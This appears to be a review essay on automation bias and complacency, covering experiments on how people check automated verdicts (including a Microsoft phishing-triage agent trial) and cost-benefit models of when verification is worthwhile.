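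The first experiment is a rough version of the test that varies the effort of checking. Students opened 97.6% of the necessary readings for the simplest faults and 93.1% for those of medium difficulty, and completed 91.1% of the necessary steps for the hardest. The aid had been right about all three kinds, and a hard fault is, if anything, a reason to trust a diagnosis less. The decline was steepest among students whose aid also offered to carry out the repair, and they mostly skipped the laborious part, adjusting the system to see how it responded. The differences are small, but their direction fits the low-effort account.

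Manzey and colleagues could see this because they had worked out in advance which readings each diagnosis required. Over the session, students opened fewer of the readings that were useful but dispensable, but still opened nearly all of the necessary ones. If the researchers had only counted clicks, they would have mistaken what was mostly growing skill for growing neglect. Some of the 209 clicks that separated Cain's two groups may also have been dispensable.

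People can also trust one function of a tool more than another, which a single rating of trust in "the system" would miss. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey gave 24 people an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some of them experienced missed alarms during training, while the others only heard that failures might occur. Those who had experienced the misses monitored the alarms better and overlooked fewer problems, but they verified the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the others. According to Manzey and colleagues, 75% of the participants in that experiment accepted a wrong diagnosis, compared with 21% in another of the group's experiments. With so few people, the lack of a difference in verification is weak evidence, but it suggests that an office whose spam filter has let a fraud through may learn to check unflagged mail more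 carefully while still accepting the filter's warnings as before.

### Attention as the common factor

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey combine such results in a model based on attention. They argue that complacency, meaning insufficient monitoring of an automated system, and automation bias are overlapping effects of where people direct their attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one. It affects both experts and beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it. Personal traits, the situation and the properties of the tool all contribute.

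The model proposed by Manzey and colleagues allows for both causal accounts. It describes a loop in which correct advice raises trust, higher trust reduces the effort spent on checking, and the absence of bad consequences reinforces the reduced checking. Once reduced checking is a habit, it may continue without the trust that started it. An analyst who has closed thousands of harmless alerts could lose faith in the scanner after reading about its failures and still skim the next alert in the usual four seconds. A questionnaire would then show that the analyst's trust had fallen, even though the alert log showed no change in checking time.

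Competition for attention cannot be the whole explanation, because Cain's students had only one task and still halved their clicking. Parasuraman and Manzey also conclude that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. The first life-support experiment supports this, as 18 of 42 students accepted a wrong diagnosis after an explicit warning. Those who had already seen the aid fail made far fewer errors, which suggests that experiencing a failure first-hand can prevent errors that a warning does not.

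### Sharing the work with a machine

Under the low-effort account, people may check less because someone else is also checking. Psychologists call this social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a task in a team than alone. It is more likely when nobody can identify individual contributions, when the partner performs well, and when the two duplicate each other's work. A clerk and a mail filter meet the last two conditions, and often the first.

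Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether people put less effort into a task when they share it with a robot. They asked 42 students to search 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracks and soldering faults. The images were blurred except inside a small window that moved with the mouse, so the software could record how much of each board a student had inspected. Half of the students worked alone. The others were told that a robot arm had already marked the defects on their boards, but the researchers had prepared the marks and the robot only simulated an inspection. The marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the session and missed five defects in the last quarter.

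Students who worked alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, and those who worked with the robot found 3.3. Yet both groups inspected around nine tenths of each board and took about the same time, which fell from 19 to 11 seconds per image with practice. They also rated their effort and sense of responsibility similarly. Cymek and colleagues infer that the students with the robot kept up the movements of searching but paid less attention, as in the life-support experiments. They suggest that recording brain activity could test this.

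The result is suggestive at best. The reported *p* value of .029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about .06. A simpler explanation than shared responsibility is that people tend to search less well for things they almost never find. For 240 boards, the robot missed no defects, so the students working with it had none left to find, while the students who worked alone kept finding defects throughout. Cymek and colleagues also did not ask about trust, so the students with the robot may have missed the later defects because they had come to believe, with good reason, that the robot found everything.

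The partner's quality seems to matter. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, which concerns pairs of human inspectors, cites earlier research in which people did not loaf beside a moderately reliable partner and a poor partner could lead them to work harder. That pattern fits the trust account at least as well as the shared-responsibility account. If the mere presence of a second inspector made people feel less responsible, a poor one should have done so too.

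### Is checking less simply what trust looks like?

A sceptic could object that the two accounts describe one thing. Trusting a bank cashier largely means no longer counting the notes, and it would be odd to claim that trust while still counting them every time. Several of the definitions that Lee and See collected treat trust as a willingness to expose oneself to risk. On this view, Cain's students showed their trust through their clicks, and the questionnaire was a poor way to detect it. Most people who open an unflagged email have formed no opinion of the filter that a questionnaire could record, so their behaviour may be the only sign of trust.

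If trust is defined as checking less, it can't explain why people check less. An analyst with 200 alerts left who thinks the scanner is nearly useless, but closes them as it suggests, would count as trusting it. Evidence of the scanner's failures would not change what this analyst does, but a shorter queue might. Using "trust" for both belief in the tool and reduced checking would hide this difference from anyone trying to change the behavior.

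In the life-support experiment, students checked less when a fault was harder to verify. A behavioural definition of trust therefore implies that they trusted the aid more on hard faults than on easy ones, even though only the amount of work had changed. The sceptic can reply that trust comes in degrees, and that the students trusted the aid enough to skip a long check but not a short one. This reply is sensible and may well describe what most people do, but it treats the effort of checking as separate from trust. To explain why a clerk paid an unflagged invoice, a researcher would then need to know both how likely the clerk thought the filter was to have missed a fraud and how much trouble calling the supplier would have been.

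## Why is a "safe" verdict questioned less than a "malicious" one?

People can trust a tool's "malicious" and "safe" verdicts to different degrees, and one kind may take far more work to check. In a trial at Microsoft, wrong "safe" verdicts appeared to change many more decisions by professional analysts than wrong "malicious" verdicts did.

### A trial with 167 security analysts

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested an AI agent that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. In the study, 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft each judged 25 emails as malicious or non-malicious, with screenshots, attachments and lists of links to examine. They earned four points for each malicious email they judged correctly and one point for each non-malicious email, and their pay depended on score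 and speed.

The experiment randomly assigned each analyst to one of three groups. The 52 analysts in the control group had no agent and received their emails in random order. Another 56 saw the agent's verdict beside each email and could open a file with its reasons. The other 59 saw no verdicts and did not know about the agent. In the last two groups, the five emails that the agent labelled malicious came before the 20 it labelled non-malicious.

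The agent had classified all 93 emails in the pool correctly, so Bono planted errors. To create a miss, he or a colleague would have needed only to reverse the verdict on a malicious email and attach generic reasons taken from a harmless email of the same kind.

Each queue contained one planted miss and one planted false alarm, so four of the five "malicious" verdicts and 19 of the 20 "non-malicious" ones were right. The instructions for analysts who saw verdicts gave these accuracy rates, about 80% for "malicious" and 95% for "non-malicious".

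The table gives the share of analysts' decisions that matched each kind of verdict. The control group never saw the verdicts, so its figures measure coincidental agreement. The last column uses the earlier correction for coincidence to estimate how often a verdict changed the mind of an analyst who would otherwise have disagreed with it.

| Agent's verdict | Saw the verdict | Control group | Difference | Disagreements given up |
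|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct "malicious" | 88% | 82% | 6 points | 33% |
| False "malicious" | 54% | 48% | 6 points | 12% |
| Correct "non-malicious" | 86% | 65% | 21 points | 60% |
| False "non-malicious" | 46% | 17% | 29 points | 35% |

Analysts who saw a false "non-malicious" verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group (*p* = .001). A false "malicious" verdict made little measurable difference: 54% of analysts who saw one misjudged the harmless email, compared with 48% of the control group (*p* = .568).

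Agreement rates alone would not have shown this asymmetry, because they were similar for both verdicts. Across a whole queue, the analysts agreed with about 81% of the "malicious" verdicts and 84% of the "non-malicious" ones. The control group's answers matched 75% and 63% of the same verdicts, respectively, so the "non-malicious" verdicts had more influence.

The asymmetry is less certain than the two *p* values suggest, because a significant effect and a non-significant one may not differ significantly. Each analyst saw only one planted error of each kind, and the difference between the 29-point and 6-point effects has a *p* value of about .07. The correct verdicts show a gap in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

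### Did analysts check the "malicious" verdicts?

Bono concludes that the analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts. One reason is that they accepted false alarms about as often as the control group misjudged the same emails. The other is that they spent 53% more time on malicious emails, 2.8 minutes each compared with 1.9 (*p* = .006). (The published table gives these times in seconds, but they match its totals for 25 emails only if they are minutes.)

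The analysts rejected nearly half of the false alarms. But the 95% interval for the effect of a false alarm runs from about −13 to +25 percentage points, so one could have swayed as many as a quarter of them. The control group also called 35% of the other harmless emails malicious. Many analysts would therefore have agreed with a false alarm after a mistaken check of their own, and their answers look the same as those of analysts who accepted the alarm without checking the email.

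The extra time is weaker evidence than it seems, because the flagged emails came first in the queue, while the control group's malicious emails were scattered through it. People usually work more slowly at the start of an unfamiliar task, as the students who inspected circuit boards did.

Bono's productivity figures suggest that the order of the emails explains much of the extra time. He attributes 17% of the gain in attacks found per minute to the verdicts and reasons, which implies that analysts given only the ordering found attacks among the first emails at roughly 85% of the rate of those who also saw verdicts. If the ordering-only group recognised 82% of these attacks, as the control group did, they must have spent slightly longer on each email than the analysts with verdicts, even though no label prompted them to.

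### Other reasons for the missed attacks

The order of the emails may also explain some of the missed attacks. In the sorted queues, the planted miss was the only attack among the last 20 emails, while the control group's queue had attacks in one of every five emails throughout. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) reviews visual search research showing that people miss rare targets disproportionately often. Analysts who had found several attacks early and then read a dozen harmless emails may have stopped expecting another.

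Data from the group with only the ordering could separate the effect of the verdict from that of the order, because its analysts met the planted miss in the same part of the queue without a verdict. Bono's comparison by type of verdict leaves this group out, so the 29 points measure the combined effect of both.

The analysts also had a good reason to question all-clears less. If they believed the stated accuracies, they would expect one in five flags to be wrong, but only one in 20 all-clears. Analysts with well-calibrated trust would therefore defer more to the all-clears, although a missed attack lost them four times as many points as a false alarm.

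The low-effort account also fits, because analysts may have used the agent's all-clears to save work. A single level of trust in the agent cannot explain why the same analysts treated its two verdicts differently. Time on non-malicious emails fell from 2.4 minutes to 1.8, but the drop is compatible with chance (*p* = .126), so it is not good evidence for this account. Because the results include no measure of trust, it is unclear whether analysts skipped the evidence or read it and believed the agent.

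### An alarm gives people something to look for

The agent's written reasons illustrate why a "safe" verdict takes more work to check. One of its "malicious" verdicts cites a fake notification from DocuSign, a service for signing documents online, with a link to an unrelated domain. An analyst can examine that link in seconds. A sample "non-malicious" verdict cites a lack of evidence of phishing, scams or malware. To refute that, the analyst has to search the whole email for evidence the agent missed. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) reports a similar asymmetry in AI models that check software for vulnerabilities.

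People can still question all-clears when they expect them to be wrong. In the gauge-monitoring experiment by Dixon and colleagues, some students had an aid that gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials, and others had one that missed 32 failures. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect. The first group followed 35% of the false alarms, while the second accepted the aid's silence in only 5% of the trials in which it missed a failure.

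This is the opposite of the pattern in the Microsoft trial, and the tools' accuracy probably explains much of the difference. When the miss-prone aid gave no alert, it was wrong 44% of the time, while the Microsoft agent's all-clears were wrong 5% of the time. The students also had only one gauge to watch and learned after every trial whether they had been right.

In the same experiment, students whose aid was prone to false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.37 seconds for students whose aid gave none. Dixon and colleagues interpret the delay as time spent checking the alarm against the gauge. They also describe an earlier experiment by Dixon and Wickens, in which pilots flew a simulated drone while an aid monitored four gauges. More misses affected only how much the pilots relied on the aid's silence, while more false alarms appeared to affect how they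 responded to both alarms and silence.

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked pilots' eyes in a similar task and found that frequent false alarms drew the pilots' attention to the gauges and away from their other work. One explanation Dixon and colleagues offer is that false alarms are easy to notice, whereas a miss may never be discovered. A person can therefore lose confidence in a tool because of its false alarms without noticing its misses.

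Security analysts have long had reason to doubt alarms. According to *Cry Wolf* (2020), network intrusion detection systems often had false alarm rates above 95%, which left analysts with hundreds or thousands of false alarms to evaluate. Analysts with that experience may well have come to Microsoft's trial in the habit of checking "malicious" verdicts. They would have had much less practice at checking "safe" verdicts, which seldom reach an analyst's queue.

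### Trust may matter less when a tool is silent

*Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey and Handley, 2016) tested whether trust explains responses to both kinds of error. Its 88 participants flew a simulated aircraft and responded to an alarm system that was right 90% or 60% of the time. The system tended to give false alarms for some participants and to miss problems for others.

More false alarms reduced compliance with alarms, and more misses reduced reliance on silence. Trust ratings helped explain the first effect statistically, but the analysis favoured the conclusion that trust played no part in the second. In *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), a dissertation on the same experiment, Chancey argues that trust influences behaviour when people recognise a risk and face an obvious choice about whether to depend on a system. People have to make that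 choice when an alarm sounds, but when there is no alarm they can carry on with what they were doing, so they may rely on the silence without considering whether they trust the system.

The separation was not complete, because among participants who faced a high risk, one component of trust, concerning how the system worked, also linked false alarms to reliance on silence. The finding may apply better to an email without a banner than to the Microsoft trial, where analysts saw an explicit "non-malicious" label and had to record a decision about every email.

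An explicit all-clear may discourage checking more than the absence of a warning does. Patterson and Kunar asked 152 people without medical training to look for cancers in 300 breast X-rays, of which 30 contained one. A computer aid flagged 20 of the cancers and 90 of the healthy images. In two experiments the aid displayed nothing on the remaining images, and in two others it labelled them "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

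Participants missed more cancers when every image carried a message than when unflagged images carried none. With the messages, they were also less willing to answer that an unflagged image showed a cancer. Silence and the explicit all-clears were both right on 180 of 190 images, or about 95%, so the message itself probably made the difference. Bono's analysts were given the same 95% figure for "non-malicious" verdicts.

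The clearest advantage came from an aid that displayed "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and showed no message on the others. When the flag read "Cancer Likely" instead, participants missed more flagged cancers than unflagged ones, which Patterson and Kunar could not explain. No group worked without an aid, so the experiments show that an explicit all-clear led to more misses than showing no message, but not whether showing no message led to more misses than having no aid.

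### Warnings make unlabelled items more credible

When a tool labels only some items, people can draw conclusions about the others. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues asked 1,568 people which of 32 news headlines, half of them false, they would consider sharing. With no labels, participants would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When 12 of the 16 false headlines carried a "FALSE" stamp, that figure fell to 16.1% for the stamped headlines but rose to 36.2% for the four unstamped ones.

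The rise is a reasonable response to incomplete checking. If *t* is the share of headlines that are true and *c* the share of false headlines that fact-checkers find and label, then the probability that an unlabelled headline is true is

*t* / (*t* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *c*)).

If half of all headlines are true (*t* = 0.5) and three quarters of the false ones are labelled (*c* = 0.75), then 80% of unlabelled headlines are true. People who trusted unlabelled headlines more were right on average, but they also put more trust in the four unlabelled false headlines.

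Pennycook and colleagues removed this effect by also stamping 12 of the 16 true headlines "TRUE". The unlabelled headlines were then half true and half false, and participants were slightly less willing to share them than participants who saw no labels. In a larger experiment with 5,271 people and a less noticeable warning, the gain in credibility for unlabelled headlines was about a third as large as the warning's own effect. Of the participants asked, 21.5% thought the unlabelled headlines had passed a check.

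A similar effect occurs with pictures. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites an experiment in which labels on AI-generated images made people more receptive to false claims shown with unlabelled, human-made images. The labels also made them more sceptical of true claims shown with AI-generated images.

Unlike fact-checkers, a mail filter scans nearly every message, so the absence of a warning banner is evidence that an email is safe. But a clerk could wrongly assume that the filter had also verified things it cannot, such as whether a supplier's new bank details are genuine.

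The "https" at the start of a web address indicates an encrypted connection, but people may take it to mean that the site is honest. In *The Impact of Secure Transport Protocols on Phishing Efficacy*, Ma, Reynolds and colleagues sent a simulated phishing email to 266 IT staff at a university. Of those who opened it, 72% followed the link when it began with "https" and 60% when it began with "http". The difference could easily be chance (*p* = .17), so the experiment is only weak evidence that people read "secure" as "safe".

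### Letting the tool close what it judges harmless

Microsoft's response to analysts' deference is to stop asking them to review "safe" verdicts. Under what Bono calls the resolve-benign protocol, the agent closes reported emails that it judges non-malicious and leaves the rest for analysts to review. It therefore decides the closed cases itself instead of advising an analyst. The product works this way by default, according to Microsoft's documentation. A Microsoft product listing describes a successor that also handles alerts about user identities and cloud services.

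The protocol can save a lot of work because, according to Microsoft, more than 90% of the emails that employees report are harmless in most organisations. Bono estimates that if about 12% of emails are malicious and the agent makes no errors, analysts who review only flagged emails find 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the control group. The figure falls to 3.1 if 20% of emails are malicious, the agent catches 80% of attacks, and 80% of its flags are correct. He argues that a second look at the cleared emails adds little protection because analysts usually agree with the agent.

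The trial's figures suggest that a second look at cleared emails is worth more than that. Analysts still caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared, while the protocol, which skips cleared emails, would catch none of them. If the agent flags 80% of attacks and analysts confirm 88% of those, the protocol catches about 70% of all attacks. Reviewing the cleared emails as well would raise the total to about 81%.

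Bono's trial tested whether, when the agent makes errors, the share of attacks caught under the protocol would stay within three percentage points of the manual result. The average share was 79% in the control group and 70% under the protocol. After adjustment for analysts' experience, the estimated loss was four points, which was not statistically significant (*p* = .497). This estimate is too imprecise to establish that the protocol is as safe as manual review.

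Analysts may also catch fewer of the agent's misses in practice than they did in the experiment. The planted misses were attacks that the agent had originally detected, and the control group caught 83% of them. An attack that the agent misses in real use is likely to be better disguised and harder for analysts to catch. The 11-point gain from reviewing cleared emails is therefore probably an upper estimate. Whether it justifies the work depends on how long the review takes and how much damage a missed attack would do.

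## When is it reasonable to check less?

A clerk who pays an unflagged invoice without looking at the bank details may be careless, or may be right that looking is not worth the trouble. A person should check a verdict when the chance that it is wrong, times the chance that checking reveals the error, times the loss avoided, exceeds the cost of checking plus the cost of the new mistakes that checking introduces. In symbols:

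*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + *m*

The last term, *m*, is the expected loss from overturning correct verdicts. For example, a clerk might mistake a supplier's new logo for a forgery and hold up a genuine payment that the tool had cleared. If *e* is the chance that someone who checks a correct verdict overturns it, and *K* is the resulting loss, then *m* = (1 − *p*)*eK*. When a tool is usually right, a person who checks everything has many more chances to introduce a mistake than to correct one.

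### What checking was worth in the Microsoft trial

In Bono's trial, 95% of the agent's "non-malicious" verdicts were right. Analysts earned four points for each attack they caught and one for each harmless email they cleared. We can use these figures to compare three ways of handling the emails the agent cleared. Bono did not make this comparison, and it ignores the time checking takes.

| Approach | Attacks caught | Harmless emails cleared | Points per email |
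|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every verdict | 0% | 100% | 0.95 |
| Judge with the verdict visible | 54% | 86% | 0.93 |
| Judge without the verdict | 83% | 65% | 0.78 |

The score for unaided judgement, for example, is 0.05 × 0.83 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.65 × 1 ≈ 0.78. Compared with accepting every verdict, unaided judgement gains 0.17 points per email by catching attacks but loses 0.33 by stopping harmless emails, so it would have been the worse choice even if it took no time.

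The gap between the top two rows is small enough to be due to chance. Each of the 56 analysts who saw verdicts judged only one planted miss, so their true rate of catching such attacks could plausibly be as high as 67%, which would close the gap.

The ranking also depends on how much a caught attack is worth. Judging with the verdict visible beats blanket acceptance only if catching an attack is worth more than about 4.9 times as much as clearing a harmless email. Unaided judgement beats blanket acceptance above a ratio of about 8, and becomes the best of the three above about 13.8. Bono chose a ratio of four to one because missed attacks do more harm than false alarms. An attack that lets an intruder into the payroll system surely does more harm than delaying 14 newsletters, so a real security team may have good reason to check emails that a participant in the trial had little reason to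 open.

The more accurate the tool's all-clears are, the more a caught attack must be worth to justify checking them. The break-even value is (1 − *p*)*e* / (*pd*). If 99% of the all-clears were right and analysts checked as well as they did with the verdict visible, catching one attack would have to be worth wrongly flagging about 26 harmless emails. If 99.8% were right, as in the first example of 1,000 emails, the figure would be about 120.

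The time required is another reason to check cleared emails less. Analysts who saw the verdicts spent about 1.8 minutes on each non-malicious email, or roughly 36 minutes on the 20 that the agent had cleared, and caught about half an attack among them on average. That is over an hour of work for each attack caught, compared with about four minutes among the flagged emails.

An analyst who accepted all 25 verdicts without opening any emails would have earned 35 of the trial's 40 points. Analysts who saw the verdicts and judged for themselves averaged about 33, and the control group averaged about 29. Bono also paid people more for speed, so his main safeguard against accepting verdicts unchecked was to pay less to anyone who did not work in good faith.

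These figures probably overstate how well people check, because the tool's real misses are likely to be harder to spot than the planted ones. If analysts caught real misses only half as often, the break-even value for judging with the verdict visible would double to about 10. The control group's 83% is probably also too high for cleared mail, since attacks were much more common in that group's queue. A well-disguised attack is no less harmful if it goes undetected, but a check that cannot reveal it wastes time.

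### Checks that cannot change the decision

A check has no value if the person would do the same thing whatever the result. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves a version of this for AI agents that must decide whether to act on stored information, verify it first, or abstain. An imperfect check is worth doing only when the stakes are in a middle range. When the stakes are lower, acting is best even after a bad result, and when they are higher, abstaining is best even after a good one.

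Suppose 1% of a clerk's invoices are fraudulent, a careful look at the email gives the right answer 90% of the time, and holding an invoice costs £20 in delay and apologies. If the email looks suspicious, the chance of fraud rises to 8.3%, and if it looks fine, it falls to 0.11%. Holding a suspicious invoice is worthwhile only if the payment exceeds £20 / 0.083, or about £240. Above £20 / 0.0011, or roughly £18,000, the clerk should hold the payment even if the email looks fine. A close look is therefore useful only between those amounts, and the range is narrower if we include the cost of the clerk's time. For the largest payments, the clerk needs a better check, such as a call to a number already on file.

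### Complacency and optimal sampling

A person who skips checks that are not worth making is not necessarily complacent. In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise machines, argued that complacency can be judged only against optimal sampling, the rate of checking that best balances the effort of each check against the harm from what goes unnoticed. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on accident investigation, quotes their objection that calling operators complacent blames them for missing signals when the fault may lie in a poorly designed system.

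A simple model illustrates why even an ideal monitor misses things. Suppose that a scanner stops updating at random, on average λ times a day, and that each day it goes unnoticed costs *h*. If a look costs *c* and an analyst looks every *T* days, the average failure lasts *T*/2 days before the analyst finds it. The total daily cost, *c*/*T* + λ*hT*/2, is lowest when

*T* = √(2*c* / (λ*h*)).

If a check takes five minutes, failures occur once in 100 days, and each day a failure goes unnoticed adds four hours of later work, the analyst loses the least time by checking about every two days. The average failure will then go unnoticed for about a day. An investigator would find that nobody had checked since the day before and might call it complacency, although the analyst had kept to the best schedule.

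Researchers have adopted the standard in their definitions of complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a questionnaire on complacency, describes complacent monitoring as suboptimal or below a normative rate. But many experiments measure something else, such as missed failures or slow responses. Cain, for instance, treated fewer clicks as complacency without working out how many the task required. Her students may have been right to inspect far fewer events with the more reliable system.

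The main difficulty is working out how much checking is optimal. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated an optimum for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and concluded that people should sample in the same way however reliable the automation is. In the scanner model, by contrast, failures that are four times rarer justify half as many looks. Whether someone counts as complacent can therefore depend on the costs the researcher assumes.

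A sampling standard also cannot detect people who look without taking in what they see. Some students in the life-support experiments opened every necessary reading and still accepted a wrong diagnosis, yet they would meet this standard.

### Herley's case for ignoring security advice

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, applied the same reasoning to the security advice that companies give the public. He argued that advice does more good than harm only if the effort of following it is less than Δ*p* × *H*, where Δ*p* is the reduction in a user's yearly chance of becoming a victim and *H* is the harm to a victim.

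Herley uses an estimate that 0.37% of users fell for phishing each year. If each victim lost ten hours clearing up, the average loss was 2.2 minutes per user per year. Reading web addresses for a minute a day to spot fake sites would take 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as long. Even advice that eliminated phishing would justify only 0.36 seconds of effort a day. A daily minute from 180 million Americans online, valued at twice the US minimum wage, came to $15.9 billion a year, while Herley put direct phishing losses at $60 million. Banks also refunded most stolen money, so users had even less reason to make the effort.

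The argument is persuasive for the average person at home, but some people have much more to lose. Suppose that one in 10,000 unflagged invoices at a university is fraudulent and that a phone call would expose four in five of the frauds. A call about a £50,000 invoice then saves £4 on average and costs £1.67, if it takes five minutes of a clerk's time at £20 an hour. A call about a £500 invoice costs the same but saves only 4p. The clerk should therefore call about the larger invoice but not the smaller one, even though the filter is equally accurate for both.

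Herley's 0.37% is the rate among people who already take some precautions. It limits what more care could save, but it doesn't measure how many more people would become victims if everyone stopped taking those precautions.

Herley criticizes advice that applies to every page a person visits, whereas a tool's warning singles out one item. In the first example of 1,000 emails, a flag raised the chance of phishing from 2% to 27%, which makes a minute of checking far more valuable. Herley similarly calls for education aimed at the users most at risk. His reasoning therefore supports skipping most checks of unflagged mail much better than it supports ignoring warnings, and he adds that users should not take the paper as encouragement to disregard security policies.

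### A limited budget for security work

Each check may be worth the effort on its own, yet all of them together may be more than a person can manage. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. (Compliance here means obeying the employer's rules, not acting on an alarm.) The paper concludes that employees weigh the burdens and benefits to themselves, and that their willingness to take on such burdens is limited, like a budget. *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides on this work, adds that the burden employees perceive matters more than the burden anyone could measure, and that the perceived burden accumulates across tasks.

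In the checking rule, *c* can change over a day. A call to a supplier may feel trivial at nine in the morning and unreasonable after a forced password change, an encryption error and six other calls. Herley similarly argues that once people have used up the effort they have available, they can follow a new piece of advice only by dropping an old one.

Seventeen interviews can suggest such a mechanism but can't show how large the budget is or when it runs out. People may also describe a habit as a calculation when an interviewer asks them to explain it. If researchers infer that someone's budget has run out only because that person stopped complying, no result could disprove the idea. To test it, they would need to measure the load separately and use it to predict which checks people will drop.

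Later work by two of the three researchers described employees differently. *"Comply or Die" Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) criticised policies that rely on prohibitions and penalties, and proposed treating employees as people who understand security and can make decisions about it. *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) drew on 118 interviews at a multinational company and argued that, besides obeying or disobeying, some employees who find the official procedure unworkable devise their own security measures.

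A clerk might skip the required call but compare the bank details with last month's invoice. The office's call log would make this look like neglect, although the comparison takes less effort and catches many of the same frauds. But improvised checks can fail in ways the clerk does not foresee, for example if last month's invoice was fraudulent too.

### When the employer bears the loss

The checking rule gives different answers to different people if one of them does the work and another suffers the loss. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, analyse this conflict mathematically. A worker in their model can do a task alone, hand it to an AI system, or hand it over and verify the result. The worker's benefit from verifying with effort *s* is

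(1 − *p*ₐ) × [(*b* + *ℓ*)*p*ᵥᵥ − *C*] × *φ*(*s*) − *C*ᵥ(*s*),

where *p*ₐ is the chance that the AI is right, *φ*(*s*) the chance of detecting an error, *C*ᵥ(*s*) the cost of verifying and *C* the cost of redoing the task. The worker gains *b* from success, loses *ℓ* from failure, and succeeds with probability *p*ᵥᵥ when working alone. This is the checking rule with the worker's own gains and losses in place of the employer's, and without a term for correct answers that the worker spoils.

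Their default values show how this can go wrong. The worker alone succeeds 75% of the time, gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure, while the employer gains 14 and loses 12. Suppose the effort of doing the task counts as a loss of 1.25 for the worker, who is very poor at spotting the AI's errors. If the AI is right 65% of the time, the worker is slightly better off doing the task alone. If the AI improves to 70%, the worker is better off accepting its answers unchecked. The success rate then falls from 75% to 70%, even though the worker knows exactly how accurate the AI is and has made no error of judgement.

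*Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) has a similar example in which a person decides whether to treat patients and can investigate first, which takes effort. Treatment brings a benefit of 1 for 30% of patients, a harm of 3 for 60%, and a benefit of 3 for the 10% who are severely ill. Without AI, investigating is worthwhile because it yields decisions worth 0.36 per patient for effort valued at 0.24, a net of 0.12. When an AI system identifies the severe cases, the person treats those and no longer investigates the others, because finding the remaining patients who would benefit is not worth the effort. The decisions are then worth only 0.30 but take no effort, so the person is better off by 0.18 even though the value of the decisions falls by 0.06.

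Both examples are theoretical, and their authors chose the numbers. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested whether changing the rewards changes behaviour. In their model, a rational person accepts an AI's answer when

*P*(AI right) ≥ *P*(person right) − *λ* / (*γ* + *β*),

where *λ* is the effort of solving the problem alone, *γ* the reward for a correct answer and *β* the penalty for a wrong one. If the effort costs 1 and the reward and penalty add up to 10, someone who would be right 85% of the time should still accept advice that is right 75% of the time.

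In one experiment, 180 people had five minutes to identify objects in distorted images, with an AI's suggestion and confidence level beside each image. With ordinary pay, participants accepted 50.5% of the suggestions without trying to solve the problem. A bonus for correct independent answers, available only when the AI was unsure, cut this to 19.9%. A smaller bonus on every image cut it to 13.0%, but participants often chose to "solve" an image and then entered the AI's answer, apparently to collect the money.

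Accuracy barely changed, rising from 64.3% to 65.3% with the targeted bonus and falling to 63.2% with the general one. Holstein and colleagues report both changes as statistically significant, but with 60 people in each group, an ordinary comparison would not distinguish effects this small from chance. The experiment is good evidence that people check less partly because checking is not rewarded, but weak evidence that paying them to check improves their decisions.

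### Attackers choose which errors get through

The errors discussed so far are accidental, but an attacker can also cause a tool to err by changing a message until the filter passes it. Herley describes how phishers responded to each new piece of advice about web addresses. When experts warned against addresses made up of numbers, phishers registered misspellings of a bank's name, and after experts warned against those too, phishers put the correct name at the start of a longer address they controlled. Herley also found that phishing sites almost never used security certificates, because a faulty certificate would trigger a warning and having none would not.

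Attackers also have the most reason to work hard when more money is at stake, so *p* and *L* tend to rise together. Multiplying an average error rate by an average loss then understates the expected loss. Of 1,000 unflagged invoices, suppose 900 are for £500 and have a 0.1% chance of being fraudulent, while 100 are for £50,000 and have a 1% chance. The average chance is 0.19% and the average invoice is £5,450, and multiplying them gives an expected loss of about £10 per invoice. The actual expected loss is about £50, nearly all of it from the large invoices. A clerk who relies on the filter's overall record would check the large invoices far too little.

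Attackers also lower *d* by choosing emails that can pass the filter. An email that passed because its address and wording looked right will probably look right to the clerk too, so repeating the filter's checks achieves little. A phone call to the supplier keeps most of its value because it doesn't depend on how the email looks. It can be reasonable to stop rereading cleared emails but still call about every large payment to a new account.

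The error rate depends on how many people check. If everyone in an office stopped examining cleared mail, an attacker would only need to get past the filter, and more attackers would find it worth trying. The office would also stop learning how often the filter fails, and would have only the vendor's figure or last year's to rely on. A team that inspects 300 cleared emails at random and finds no attack can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of cleared emails are attacks, provided its inspections are reliable.

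### Skills that people stop using

Skipping checks may also make later ones less effective. Holstein and colleagues cite research suggesting that passive reliance on AI can erode expertise over time, and a study that found less brain activity in people who used AI from the start than in people who worked alone first. If an analyst's ability to spot attacks fades in the same way, *d* will fall after months of accepting all-clears. Even if skipping the check made sense for each email, the team may then be unable to cope when the tool fails.

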